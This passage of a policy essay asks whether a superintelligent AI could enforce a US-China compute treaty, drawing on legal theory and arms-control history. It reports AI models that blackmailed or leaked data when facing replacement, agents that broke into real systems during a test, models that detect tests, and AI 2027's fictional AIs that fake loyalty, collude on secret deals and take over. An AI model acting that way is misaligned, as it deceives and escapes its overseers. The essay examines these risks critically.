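*AI 2027* illustrates how hard it is to settle such a suspicion. American diplomats tell their Chinese counterparts that China's AI is probably pretending to be loyal, and offer to prove it if China hands over the weights. The Chinese suspect a trick and decline. The Americans then supply tests that China can run itself, and China's AI passes. But that AI ran security at the data centres where the tests took place, so the Americans don't believe the result. Lie detectors for the politicians wouldn't help, since neither side would trust a detector that the other side's AIs had built.

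In that story the Chinese AI is disloyal. It helps its American counterpart draft a peace treaty for the public and a secret agreement about who will own the resources of space, and Consensus-1 enforces both. A couple of years later the Chinese government falls in a coup the AIs planned. In the ending without a slowdown, both AIs are disloyal. They design Consensus-1 as a compromise between their own goals, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone. Kokotajlo and his colleagues invented these events, so they aren't evidence of how likely such a betrayal is. But the story illustrates a danger that a perfectly reliable enforcer would make worse. If AIs negotiate the deal and design the machine that upholds it, the machine may enforce an agreement that no human has seen.

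Today's AI systems provide some evidence, and it isn't reassuring. *Treaty-Following AI* cites tests in which leading models, acting as agents, resorted to blackmail or leaked sensitive information when they faced replacement or a change in their goals. They often did so despite direct orders not to. Researchers had staged these situations to provoke bad behaviour, so the results don't show how often it would occur in ordinary work.

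In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A guarantor would have to stay within its instructions while holding far more power than those agents had.

Developers and outside testers also found in 2025 and 2026 that models can often tell a test from real use. Suppose B is 80% confident that a guarantor is loyal, and that a loyal one would pass every test. A pass should raise B's confidence to about 98% if a disloyal guarantor would pass only 10% of the time, but to only about 82% if a disloyal one would recognise the test and pass 90% of the time. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo says that a misaligned AI that understands its situation may hide its goals until it no longer has to, so its developers may discover the failure too late.

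None of this proves that a superintelligent guarantor would be untrustworthy. The methods for building one would probably be very different from today's, and its designers might have much better tools for examining it. But A and B couldn't assume that a more capable AI would be easier to check.

### Better than the alternative

A defender of the guarantor can reply that each rival only has to expect a better result with the deal than without it, and doesn't need certainty. If a rival thought that a continued race had a 30% chance of ending in its destruction, it could reasonably accept a guarantor with a 10% chance of an equally disastrous betrayal. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted imperfect assurance in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty.

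The defender can add that trust may grow gradually. By the time a guarantor is possible, A and B may already depend on AI to run their armies and economies, so trusting an AI with a treaty would seem a smaller step. Very capable AIs could also inspect each other's weights or train a successor together, and might notice sabotage that human engineers would miss.

This is a good argument about what A and B should do if their estimates are sound, but those estimates may come from the AIs. In *AI 2027*, the American AI persuades the US military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while its Chinese counterpart tells Beijing the same about America. An adviser can make a poor guarantor look acceptable by making the alternative look worse. The argument also leaves out C, which would share the 10% risk of catastrophe without having accepted it.

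A and B may also have better alternatives than an unrestrained race. If they could reduce their 30% risk to 8% by monitoring chips and keeping their own off switches, a guarantor with a 10% risk of betrayal would be the worse choice.

### A treaty against building the guarantor

A superintelligent guarantor couldn't enforce one important kind of agreement, which is an agreement to delay superintelligence. If A and B signed their compute treaty for that purpose, the delay would be over by the time the guarantor existed. They could exempt a single joint project from the cap, but that project would carry the danger they wanted to postpone. If it succeeded, engineers from both states might also go home knowing how to build another superintelligence.

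*AI 2027* argues in an appendix that binding a superintelligence to a treaty is impossible today but will be easy once people know how to align one with a written specification. If that's right, the guarantor will become available only after someone has solved the alignment problem that a delay is supposed to give people time to solve.

A and B would need other protection while they installed the guarantor. In *AI 2027* the chip replacement takes several months, and with slower factories it might take a year. Meanwhile, inspectors could check that most of the old chips were switched off, or cut the high-speed cables that let thousands of chips train one model together. These methods are crude and expensive, but inspectors can use them without having to trust an AI.

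Weaker AI might be able to guarantee some agreements. Treaty-following agents don't have to be superintelligent, and *AGI and Lock-in* assumes AI at roughly human level. Such systems could help enforce a ban on superintelligence if the parties trusted them and they could detect a secret project run by a smarter AI. A superintelligent guarantor is better suited to agreements that will still matter after superintelligence arrives, such as a ban on new weapons or a division of resources in space.

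### A delay without a guarantor

In *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, the AI Futures Project proposes a deal for the earlier period. The nonprofit research group, which also produced *AI 2027*, describes what it thinks governments should do. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would slow research, force AI companies to be more open, and spread power across more companies and countries.

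The plan, called Plan A, has no global enforcer. Each country regulates its own companies and can verify what other countries are doing. As Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, verification is possible because about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. The first monitoring hardware would cost less than ten billion dollars and would add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Someone could still run a secret project on smuggled chips, but it would fall behind the open projects.

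*AI 2027* describes how the hardware might work. A sealed box around each chip would contain a device that checked what the chip was doing and reported it. Each side would help design the other's boxes, supervise their installation and send inspectors to look for tampering. *AI 2027* predicts that both sides would hide some chips anyway. Under a complete moratorium, a hidden cluster with 5% of a country's former computing power could do research at roughly 5% of the former speed. That might not matter in the short run, but over many years the country that was better at smuggling would gain the advantage.

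Plan A also tries to limit the damage if the deal collapses. Kokotajlo points out that countries would keep building data centres during the delay. If they resumed racing several years later, they might have ten or a hundred times as much computing power, and the race would be even faster than the one they had avoided. He therefore wants the new data centres to be destroyed if the agreement breaks down, so that everyone returns to roughly their starting position. A state would then gain less by waiting until it was stronger and walking out. This reduces the commitment problem but doesn't remove it, because each side would have to be able to destroy the other's new data centres or believe that the other would destroy its own.

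Readers who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement raised a more serious objection. The plan requires companies to publish their research, and somebody might discover a method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. Monitoring large data centres would then be of little use, and either government could run the method in secret. Another reader replied that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of computing power, and the plan also includes measures to slow that progress. If the critics are right, the parties might need an enforcer that could find a small hidden project anywhere on Earth. A superintelligence might do that, but the parties would have agreed not to build one.

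Plan A estimates a 5% to 20% chance that governments will adopt something like it. Even if they do, Kokotajlo puts the chance of a total catastrophe at roughly 15%. He defends the plan by arguing that every alternative is worse, and a defender of a guarantor would argue the same way. But Plan A would require A and B to give up much less than a guarantor would, since each keeps its own government and forces if the deal fails.

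Kokotajlo expects the two countries to cooperate continuously rather than just sign a treaty. He compares the plan to the cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Second World War, when officials who distrusted one another were constantly in touch about who would do what. If a deal on AI worked like that, officials would settle much of it as they went along, so there would be little written text for a machine to enforce.

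## Can a guarantor apply a treaty without deciding what it should mean?

A and B would have to write their guarantor's instructions in words, and developer D would eventually do something those words didn't clearly cover. The treaty caps each "training run" at 10^26 operations but doesn't define the term, so it would be unclear how the cap applies to three of D's projects.

One is a model that solves hard problems. D starts by spending 8 × 10^25 operations on pre-training, in which the model learns to predict huge amounts of text. D then uses reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics and programming. This takes another 5 × 10^25 operations, 4 × 10^25 for generating attempts and 1 × 10^25 for adjusting the model to favour the successful ones. If everything counts as one run, D has used 1.3 × 10^26 operations and broken the treaty. If generating attempts doesn't count, D has used 9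 × 10^25 and kept to it.

D also makes a small model by distillation, which means training it to imitate a larger one. Training the small model takes 2 × 10^25 operations and training the larger one took 9 × 10^25, which together exceed the cap. If the guarantor adds the two figures, a company that distils fifty small models from one large one will have the large one's operations counted fifty times. If it never adds them, D can avoid the cap by distilling a model that someone trained in State C, where there is no cap.

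Finally, D trains ten specialist models with 9 × 10^25 operations each and links them so that they answer questions as one system. Each run is legal, but training the whole system took nine times the permitted amount of computation.

A and B could have defined a training run as any computation that adjusts a model's parameters. That definition would bring reinforcement learning under the treaty, but it wouldn't settle whether to count the attempts, and it wouldn't address distillation or the ten specialists.

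### Text, purpose and practice

Article 31 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969* requires an interpreter to read a treaty in good faith and give its terms their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of its object and purpose. The interpreter must also consider what the parties later agreed about the treaty, and any later practice that shows such agreement. Under Article 32, the interpreter may use the negotiating record to confirm a reading, or to find the meaning when Article 31 leaves it ambiguous or leads to an absurd result. *Treaty-Following AI* points out that the Convention doesn't specify who may interpret a treaty, so it doesn't expressly exclude a machine.

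These rules could support different answers about D's reinforcement learning. Engineers talk about a "pre-training run" and an "RL run", so the ordinary meaning suggests two runs, both legal. According to the preamble, the treaty's purpose is to prevent dangerously capable AI, and reinforcement learning makes a model more capable, so the purpose suggests counting it. But if both states have reported only pre-training for three years and neither has objected, that practice favors D. The negotiating record shows that B once proposed counting reinforcement learning and then dropped the idea. A says B gave up the point, while B says its negotiators thought the treaty already covered it.

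The Convention assigns no weights to these elements. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the rules, expected interpreters to reach a meaning by considering them all together. A superintelligence could collect the evidence better than any lawyer, but it would still have to decide how much three years of silence should count against a preamble. Purpose is an especially uncertain guide when a treaty is a compromise. A and B wanted to slow AI down, but they also wanted their companies to be free to work below the cap. A guarantor that considered only the first aim would resolve every doubt against D.

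A party could also tamper with the evidence. *Treaty-Following AI* describes a network of websites that published up to 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day in 2025, probably to influence what chatbots learned. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated false stories at least a third of the time. A state that wanted a favourable reading could fill the internet with invented examples of how the treaty had been applied. A and B could prevent this by limiting the guarantor to records that both had authenticated.

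### Applying a standard and choosing one

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that better drafting can't remove these doubts, because rules in ordinary language have an "open texture". They clearly apply to some cases, but in others it's uncertain whether they apply. A rule against vehicles in a park plainly excludes cars, but it's less clear whether it excludes a child's electric toy car. Hart traced the problem to two human handicaps. Lawmakers can't know everything that will happen, and because they haven't imagined every case, their aim is partly undecided. Until somebody thinks of the toy car, nobody has settled how much quiet in the park to give up for children's pleasure.

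Superintelligence would help with the first handicap, since it might have predicted distillation and asked A and B about it before they signed. The second is harder because there may be no hidden intention to discover afterwards. If A and B never considered whether they feared the single most powerful model or the spread of many powerful models, their aim doesn't settle the distillation case, and someone has to complete that aim.

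Ronald Dworkin, Hart's best-known critic, distinguished several meanings of "discretion" in *The Model of Rules* (1967). Suppose a lieutenant orders a sergeant to take his five most experienced men on patrol. The sergeant has to use judgment because experience is hard to measure, but the order sets a standard that he can fail to meet. Dworkin called this weak discretion. If the order is to pick any five men, the sergeant has strong discretion, because the order sets no standard for choosing among them. He can still choose stupidly, but any five men will satisfy the order.

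Under this distinction, the reinforcement learning case needs weak discretion. The evidence conflicts, but the guarantor is trying to find out what A and B agreed, and a good lawyer could tell it that it was mistaken. The case of the ten specialist models also seems manageable if D planned from the start to combine them. A cap that anyone could avoid by dividing the work would be pointless, and interpreters are supposed to prefer readings that let a treaty have its effect. The case is harder if ten separate companies train the models and later share a service, because the treaty doesn't say how closely runs must be linked to count as one. The distillation case has the same gap. In both, the guarantor would be exercising something close to strong discretion.

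Dworkin would have objected to that conclusion. He thought that when the rules don't settle a case, judges are still bound by principles, such as that nobody should profit from their own wrong. In *Law's Empire* (1986) he argued that a judge should choose the interpretation that fits the legal record and also shows it in its best moral light. A guarantor that followed Dworkin would always have a standard, but to apply it, the guarantor would have to judge which treaty would have been better, and the proposal was meant to avoid that policy judgment.

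Dworkin also used "weak discretion" to mean the authority to make a decision that no higher official can overturn. A guarantor that neither state could overrule would have this discretion even when it was only applying a clear standard.

### Could a longer treaty close the gaps?

Machines could at least help A and B write a more detailed treaty. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that since AI agents can search very long documents quickly, states could draft treaties with separate rules for individual data centres and conditional rules for technologies that don't exist yet. It also warns that negotiators may lack the time or agreement to write such a text, and that adding clauses creates more possible conflicts between them.

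Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't settle what happens in every situation. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (1986) asked who decides in the situations the contract leaves out. They called the power to decide in those situations the residual right of control, and treated owning something as having that right over it. The theory, which Hart and John Moore developed in later papers, shows why it matters who holds the right even before a gap appears.

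Suppose D could spend 60 on developing a new method of distillation that would be worth 100. If D needs B's permission to use it, B can wait until D has spent the money and then demand half of the 100. D would get back only 50 of the 60 it spent, so it doesn't start, even though the project would have produced a net gain of 40. If everything that the treaty doesn't forbid is allowed, D goes ahead and B has to accept the consequences, though B may well prefer that D never start. If the guarantor decides, both states will plan around what they expect it to do. Someone always has to make the decisions that an incomplete treaty leaves open, so anyone proposing a neutral enforcer has to say who will make them.

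In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999), Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole disputed how much it matters that two parties may be unable to describe future events. They argued that the parties may still be able to foresee what those events could be worth to them. In that case, they can agree on a procedure now and fill in the description later.

A small example shows how such a procedure could work. After the treaty is signed, a new technique appears that nobody had imagined. Permission to use it is worth 8 to A and would cost B 2. Under the treaty, A has to state the value and pay B half of it, so an honest A pays 4 and keeps 4. A could claim a value of only 6 and pay 3, but if B suspects a lie, it can challenge the claim. A then pays a fine of 20 and is offered permission at a price of 7, just above the value it claimed. If A accepts, it has shown that it lied, and B receives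 the fine. If A refuses, B has to pay a fine of 20 too. Having lied, A would lose 19 by accepting and 20 by refusing, so it would accept, and B would profit from the challenge. If A had told the truth, the offer would have been above 8, A would have refused, and B would have lost money. A therefore tells the truth and B doesn't challenge.

This is the best theoretical reply to the claim that gaps force a guarantor to make policy. The guarantor in the example collects statements and moves money without needing an opinion about the technique.

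But the procedure requires B to know what the permission is worth to A, and rival states hide such information. Both also have to foresee the range of possible values, which is difficult if the technique might cause a catastrophe of unknown probability. The threat of fines also has to be believable. If A refuses the offer, both states owe 20, and both would like to cancel the debt. Hart and Moore stressed that parties can renegotiate in this way, and if everyone expects them to, the threat may no longer deter anyone. A guarantor could collect the fines anyway, but it would then be enforcing a penalty that every party wanted to drop, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that its authority comes from their choices.

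### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union had a dispute of this kind in the 1980s over the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which allowed them only very limited defences against long-range missiles. Article V, as summarised by the nuclear security nonprofit NTI, banned developing, testing or deploying systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Article II described an ABM system as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. In a separate text, Agreed Statement D, the two sides promised to discuss specific limits in a joint commission if anyone created systems based on "other physical principles", such as lasers.

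In 1983 President Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on missile defence that included lasers in space. His national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television on 6 October 1985 that the treaty permitted testing and developing such weapons and restricted only their deployment. Until then, the Reagan administration had told Congress and US allies that Article V applied to every technology. Officials called the new reading, which permitted more, "broad" and the old one "narrow".

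Supporters of the new reading had a real argument from the text. According to *ABM Treaty Interpretation* (1987), if Article II already covered future inventions, Agreed Statement D would be superfluous. Defenders of the old reading replied that the word "currently" made the list in Article II a set of examples. On their view, Agreed Statement D was still needed because Article V didn't ban fixed land-based lasers.

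Paul Nitze, one of the treaty's negotiators, was by then a senior adviser in the Reagan administration. The day after the broadcast, he told McFarlane in *Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State* that the legal issue was ambiguous. He reported that in the original talks the Americans had wanted strict controls on futuristic weapons and the Soviets had resisted. Now the Americans wanted the looser reading. He also warned that the new method of reading the treaty, sentence by sentence, could backfire. Washington was accusing Moscow of violating the treaty with a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Soviet defence relied on the wording of a single sentence that allowed radars for tracking objects in space, while the American accusation relied on the intent of the treaty as a whole. If the United States read its own obligations the new way, it could hardly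 object when the Soviet Union did the same.

Nitze saw no urgent need for the change, since the planned five-year, $26 billion programme fitted within the old reading. After the announcement, Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiating team, complained that the new reading would gut the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact*, and many European allies opposed it. Secretary of State George Shultz then promised to keep to the narrow reading in practice while insisting that the broad one was fully justified. The Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Assails Administration on ABM Policy* reported that Senator Sam Nunn found no statement explicitly supporting the administration in the record of the Senate's approval of the treaty. Congress restricted the tests through the defence budget. The disagreement held up negotiations on strategic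 weapons for nearly four years, until the Soviet Union stopped insisting that it be settled as a condition of a deal.

A guarantor could probably have decided this dispute using only weak discretion. Both governments had acted on the restrictive reading for thirteen years, and the Nixon administration had presented the treaty to the Senate that way. Nitze's doubts show the answer wasn't obvious, but the question was at least about what the two sides had agreed to.

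A less famous and harder question was what counted as a "component" under the treaty. Fifteen years after the negotiations, Nitze discussed the treaty with John Rhinelander, the American delegation's former legal adviser. Both played down the fight over broad and narrow readings, and the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records Rhinelander's view that the definition of "component" was the real issue. A weak laser in space might only measure distances, while a very strong one could destroy a missile. The treaty set a limit of three million watt-square metres for some radars but no limit for lasers. Nitze described a Soviet scientist's proposal to agree on a threshold for each technology. Those thresholds could not be derived from the 1972 text, so a guarantor that had to rule on a laser would have had to invent one.

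The governments themselves found such lines difficult. In later agreements on defences against shorter-range missiles, they used an interceptor speed of 3 kilometres a second as a boundary. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*, the agreements allowed slower systems if the parties didn't test them against fast, long-range targets. Each country was still to judge for itself whether its faster systems complied.

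### The WTO's Appellate Body

Nobody had the authority to give a final answer in the ABM dispute, but the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body had that authority in trade disputes. From 1995, governments that lost a case could appeal to three of its seven members, whose rulings took effect unless every WTO member, including the winner, agreed to reject them. Under the founding agreements, the judges were supposed to clarify existing rules without adding to anyone's obligations. Only the member governments could adopt official interpretations, by a three-quarters majority, and they never did. As *Treaty-Following AI* notes, the judges came to play a much larger role in interpretation than that arrangement suggested.

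The most bitter dispute concerned zeroing, an American method of calculating "dumping", which means exporting goods for less than they sell for at home. Suppose a company sells a machine for 100 at home, and exports one for 90 and another for 110. On average it isn't dumping. American officials counted the export at 90 as 10 of dumping and the export at 110 as zero instead of minus 10, so they found dumping of 10 and could charge an extra duty. The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against zeroing. The United States answered that it had never agreed to give it up.

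Negotiators had tried to prevent such a clash with a special rule in the Anti-Dumping Agreement. If a provision has more than one permissible interpretation, judges must accept a government's measure that rests on any of them. But the judges first had to decide which interpretations were permissible, and they concluded that none of those allowed zeroing.

American governments of both parties complained that the body treated its earlier rulings as precedents, missed its 90-day deadline and created obligations that members hadn't accepted. Under President Obama, the United States blocked the reappointment of individual judges, and from 2017 the Trump administration blocked all appointments. In December 2019 two more terms ended, leaving one judge, too few to hear a new appeal. A government that loses a case can now leave the dispute unresolved by appealing to a body that can't sit. The EU and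 a group of other members set up a substitute for appeals among themselves.

Karen Alter's *Agents or Trustees?* (2008) may help explain what went wrong. An agent does a job for its principals, who can correct it by cutting its budget, replacing it or rewriting its instructions. Governments choose a trustee for its expertise or reputation and let it use its own judgment, often on behalf of someone else. Alter argued that international courts are usually trustees, and that governments influence them mainly by arguing about whether their rulings are legitimate. On this account, the Appellate Body behaved like a trustee when the United States thought it had hired an agent. The United States then used its control over appointments to punish the Appellate Body as if it were an agent, which suggests that such threats matter more than Alter allowed.

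A and B would have to decide whether to build an agent, which they could correct whenever they disliked a ruling, or a trustee, which they couldn't. If they built an agent, the state that lost a ruling would try to correct it. A trustee would have control of their chips, and they couldn't disable it the way member governments disabled the WTO's Appellate Body, by refusing to fill its seats.

### How AI systems interpret law

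A defender might hope that a machine would at least follow the law more strictly than a human judge. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran tested this in *Judge AI* (2025) by giving OpenAI's GPT-4o the materials from an earlier experiment by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn. In that experiment, US federal judges had 55 minutes to decide an appeal in a war crimes case. Spamann and Klöhn varied how far a precedent supported the defendant and how sympathetic he seemed. The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, but the defendant's character, which was legally irrelevant, had a large one. GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character, and Posner and Saran couldn't get it to behave like the judges by changing its instructions.

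In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), the same researchers tested a newer model, GPT-5, on a car accident case. GPT-5 gave the legally correct result every time, compared with 52% for federal judges. This is encouraging for weak discretion, but the researchers could score the answers only because the case had a correct one. An interpreter that sticks to the rules is less useful for distillation, where A and B supplied no rule.

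Other studies found that models' readings were unstable. Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme (2025) took 500 questions from real cases and asked leading models which side should win. Even at settings meant to remove randomness, the models sometimes gave different answers to an identical question. In *Not Ready for the Bench* (2025), Abhishek Purushothama and colleagues asked models whether ordinary terms covered particular situations, and found that changing the question's format could change the conclusion greatly. The models' answers also matched those of ordinary people only weakly or moderately. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and later ones may well be more consistent. Still, instability matters more in a guarantor than in a chatbot, because if the wording of a question can change the answer, A and B will argue over who words it.

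Unlike instability, a persuasive mistake might not be easy to notice. *Treaty-Following AI* reports that training on human feedback can make models better at convincing people that they're right without making them right more often. It also warns that an AI with enough legal skill could justify itself so well that nobody would detect a flawed argument. To guard against this, the parties could test the system on many invented cases before installing it, and accept it if its readings satisfy both of them, whatever reasoning it used, but this only works for the kinds of case they think of.

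### Ways to avoid choosing

The guarantor could refuse to fill gaps and ask A and B instead. This leaves policy decisions to the parties, and the ABM Treaty had a commission for this purpose. But by the time D has a new technique, A and B know that only A benefits. They may never agree, and the guarantor still has to do something while they argue.

The guarantor could do nothing until the parties answered. A three-month training run would finish before many committees had met, so this default would favour whoever acted first. If the guarantor stopped every doubtful project instead, B could block D's work by withholding an answer. Either default gives one side a stronger position in the talks. A and B could choose the default when they sign, before they know who will gain from it. They could also set different defaults for different risks, such as pausing projects that can't be undone and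 letting the others continue.

They could also agree on a method of interpretation. Article 31 of the Vienna Convention lets parties give a term a special meaning, and *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that they could tell AI agents to rely on particular sources or rank some rules above others. A rule such as "in doubt, count every operation" would settle the reinforcement learning case. But someone would still have to decide when there is doubt, as the history of zeroing shows.

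A more ambitious remedy would be for the guarantor to simulate the treaty's negotiators accurately, tell them about distillation and enforce whatever they agreed. This would help where they shared an aim and simply missed a case. But negotiators often leave a term vague because they can't agree on anything more precise, so a faithful simulation might end without a deal on distillation, or without any treaty at all. The guarantor would also have to decide how long the simulated talks lasted, what the negotiators knew and how much pressure each was under, and each of those choices could change the result.

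*Treaty-Following AI* prefers to keep a human authority for the hardest cases. A special tribunal could interpret the treaty, rule on hypothetical cases in advance and build up a body of decisions for AI agents to follow. The guarantor would then enforce the tribunal's rulings, as a bailiff does for a court. Of the remedies here, this one does most to keep the machine from making policy, because people appointed by A and B would decide what the treaty means. But the tribunal could drift away from what the states wanted, as critics say the Appellate Body did, and it would be slower than the machines it instructed. A and B would also have to trust the guarantor to refer the cases that were truly in doubt.

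### Principles and wiser interpreters

All of these remedies try to limit the guarantor's judgment. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt has suggested relying on it instead. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (Forethought and finm, 2026) argues that rivals should consider some deals about the distant future before they know who will come out ahead, and it includes ways to cancel deals that were clearly misconceived. In a comment on the paper, Cotton-Barratt asked why the parties shouldn't use the same mechanism for the whole deal. They could state only the general principles of the exchange and trust smarter and wiser future actors to interpret them fairly and benevolently. He offered this idea tentatively, and thought that truly wise deals would probably look quite different from any outlined so far.

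The suggestion has a clear advantage over a detailed treaty that goes wrong. If A and B had agreed only that neither would endanger the other by developing AI too fast, D couldn't evade the agreement by dividing a run into ten parts, and nobody would have to argue about the word "run".

But the interpreter would have to decide how fast is too fast. It could set the cap at 10^26 operations or 10^24, count distillation or ignore it, and change its mind as it learned more. A and B would have consented only to a principle and an interpreter, which would then write the rules. Unlike a pure policy-maker, it would work on a subject the parties had chosen, and they could appeal to the principle when they thought the interpreter was wrong. In daily practice they might not notice the difference, especially if they couldn't follow its reasons.

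A and B could adopt a limited version of the idea. They might state a principle, let the guarantor decide which kinds of computation count, and forbid it from moving the cap outside the range 10^25 to 10^26. The guarantor would still make policy within that range, but D would know in advance the tightest cap it could face.

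## How much judgment goes into finding a breach and answering it?

Even if A and B have settled what every word of their treaty means, the guarantor still has to find out what happened inside A's data centres, and its instruments will sometimes be wrong. They might flag a company for training a new model when it is only running an existing one for millions of users, or miss a training run spread over many buildings.

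Suppose the guarantor checks each state once a month, and in any given month there is a 0.5% chance that the state is breaking the cap. The guarantor catches 95% of violations and raises a false alarm in 1% of the months when the state complies. In 20,000 checks, we would expect 100 violations, of which the guarantor would catch 95, and 199 false alarms from the other 19,900 checks. Only 95 of the 294 alarms, about one in three, would be real. A state that never cheated would have about a 70% chance (1 − 0.99^120) of at least one false alarm in ten years.

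The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how often states cheat. If the monthly chance of a violation were 0.05%, only about one alarm in 22 would be real. A successful guarantor would tend to lower this share, since it would deter most cheating while its instruments produced as many false alarms as before. It therefore needs some estimate of how likely a government is to cheat before it can judge whether an alarm is real. A and B could tell it to use the same estimate for both of them, though that would be less accurate if one had already cheated twice.

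A second check would help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first check's errors. With the same error rates, it would confirm about 90 of the 95 real alarms but only about 2 of the 199 false ones. But an odd workload that caused an error in one instrument might well cause one in the next. The second check also takes time, and a large training run may last only three months.

### Where to set the alarm

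The guarantor's instruments would probably give a reading on a scale, and someone would have to choose the reading that triggers the alarm. The table shows how the example changes as that threshold moves. It assumes that readings from months with and without a breach form two overlapping bell curves.

| False alarms per innocent month | Violations caught | Alarms that are real | Honest state's chance of a false alarm in ten years |
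|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | 9% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 95% | 32% | 70% |
| 0.1% | 81% | 80% | 11% |
| 0.01% | 60% | 97% | 1% |

At the strictest setting, an honest state is almost safe from false accusation, but two in five violations go undetected. A superintelligence might build instruments that improved every row, but as long as the curves overlapped, it would still have to trade false accusations against missed violations.

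How sure the guarantor should be before it punishes depends on how bad each mistake is. Let *W* be the harm done by a wrongful penalty and *M* the harm done by leaving a real violation unpunished. If the guarantor thinks the probability of guilt is *g*, the expected harm is (1 − *g*)*W* from punishing and *gM* from doing nothing, so punishing is better when *g* is above *W*/(*W* + *M*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the guarantor should punish whenever guilt is more likely than not, which is roughly the standard in many civil courts. If a wrongful penalty is nineteen times worse, it should wait until it is 95% sure, which is closer to the standard in a criminal court. No instrument can measure *W* and *M*, because they depend on how much A and B fear AI and how much they fear each other.

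A and B could choose the numbers themselves, and there is a precedent in nuclear inspections. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) proposed numerical goals for these inspections in 1977. The goals covered how much missing material mattered, how quickly inspectors should notice it, how likely they should be to notice it, and how often they could raise a false alarm. The agency's founding documents for these inspections had left all four undefined.

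But choosing an error rate only works for evidence whose errors someone has measured. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* relies heavily on whistleblowers and on the parties' own spies. If B hands over a recording in which A's minister orders a secret training run, the guarantor has to decide whether B forged it. The draft agreement requires "credible evidence" for drastic action, which leaves that decision to whoever is judging.

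The parties can reduce the harm from a low threshold by attaching only mild consequences to it. Under the same draft, a state accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If that fails, inspectors can demand access to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. Each inspection needs consensus on an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could apparently veto an inspection of its own territory. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version from If Anyone Builds It, required only a majority of a council of fifteen. A guarantor could order the inspection without either state's consent, which is one of the clearer advantages of using one.

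### The 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing one, which US officials later identified as the 9M729. Russia said the missile could fly no further than 480 kilometres.

Dan Coats, the American director of national intelligence, explained the accusation in 2018. The treaty let a country test a missile over long distances from a fixed launcher on land if it meant to base the missile elsewhere, such as on ships. Coats said that Russia had flown the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flown the same missile over shorter distances from a mobile one. Together, the tests gave Russia a mobile missile of the banned kind. The United States kept much of its evidence secret to protect its sources. In January 2019 Russia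 showed the launcher and the missile's container to foreign officers and journalists. American officials stayed away, arguing that nobody could tell a missile's range by looking at it. The treaty's regular inspections had ended in 2001.

A guarantor with access to the test data could have settled, without exposing any spies, how far the missile flew. Deciding how to respond would have been harder. The United States protested and imposed sanctions for years, then withdrew from the treaty in August 2019. President Trump had also complained that China, which had never signed, was free to build such missiles. A finding against Russia would have served an American government that wanted either the missiles destroyed or an excuse to leave. If Anyone Builds It notes that Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by the treaty either.

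### Accident, intent and developer D

Suppose the treaty clearly requires D's two stretches of training from the first example to be added together, so D is 20% over the cap. The guarantor still has to decide how much A is to blame.

International law holds a state responsible for a company's conduct if the state directed that conduct or failed in its own duty to prevent it, but generally not for everything its companies do. The draft from If Anyone Builds It creates such a duty by having each state promise not to permit oversized runs by anyone in its jurisdiction. A state that discovers such a run must report and halt it.

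A and B could agree that A pays whenever D breaks the cap, even if A didn't know about it. A would then have a strong reason to supervise D, and the guarantor wouldn't have to investigate what ministers knew. But B could profit by planting an engineer inside D to cause a violation. B would have much less reason to do this if A were liable only when it was careless, but the guarantor would then have to decide how much supervision a careful government would have provided.

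Intent is similarly difficult to judge. The same draft treats any unauthorised run over its limits as an attempt to create superintelligence. Inspectors then don't have to argue about motives, but they must treat a laboratory with a faulty counter like a secret weapons programme. A guarantor that did consider motives could look for deleted logs or disguised electricity use. It would still have to decide how much concealment proves a plan to cheat, since companies also hide their work from competitors.

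### Do most violations come from cheating?

The guarantor's response should depend on why states break treaties, and scholars disagree about that. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue that states seldom set out to violate an agreement. They blame most violations on ambiguous language, on governments that lack the means to do what they promised, and on the time that large changes take. Four years after countries signed the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only about half had fully met its reporting rules. Most of the others were developing countries without the necessary expertise. Rich states fail too, as when Iraq's nuclear weapons programme bought equipment from suppliers in the United States and West Germany despite both governments' export controls.

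Chayes and Chayes also think a treaty can survive a good deal of misbehaviour. They compare it to a speed limit that drivers routinely exceed by ten miles an hour without anyone concluding the law has failed. On this view, if D goes 1% over the cap because of an accounting error, the guarantor should help A improve its accounting.

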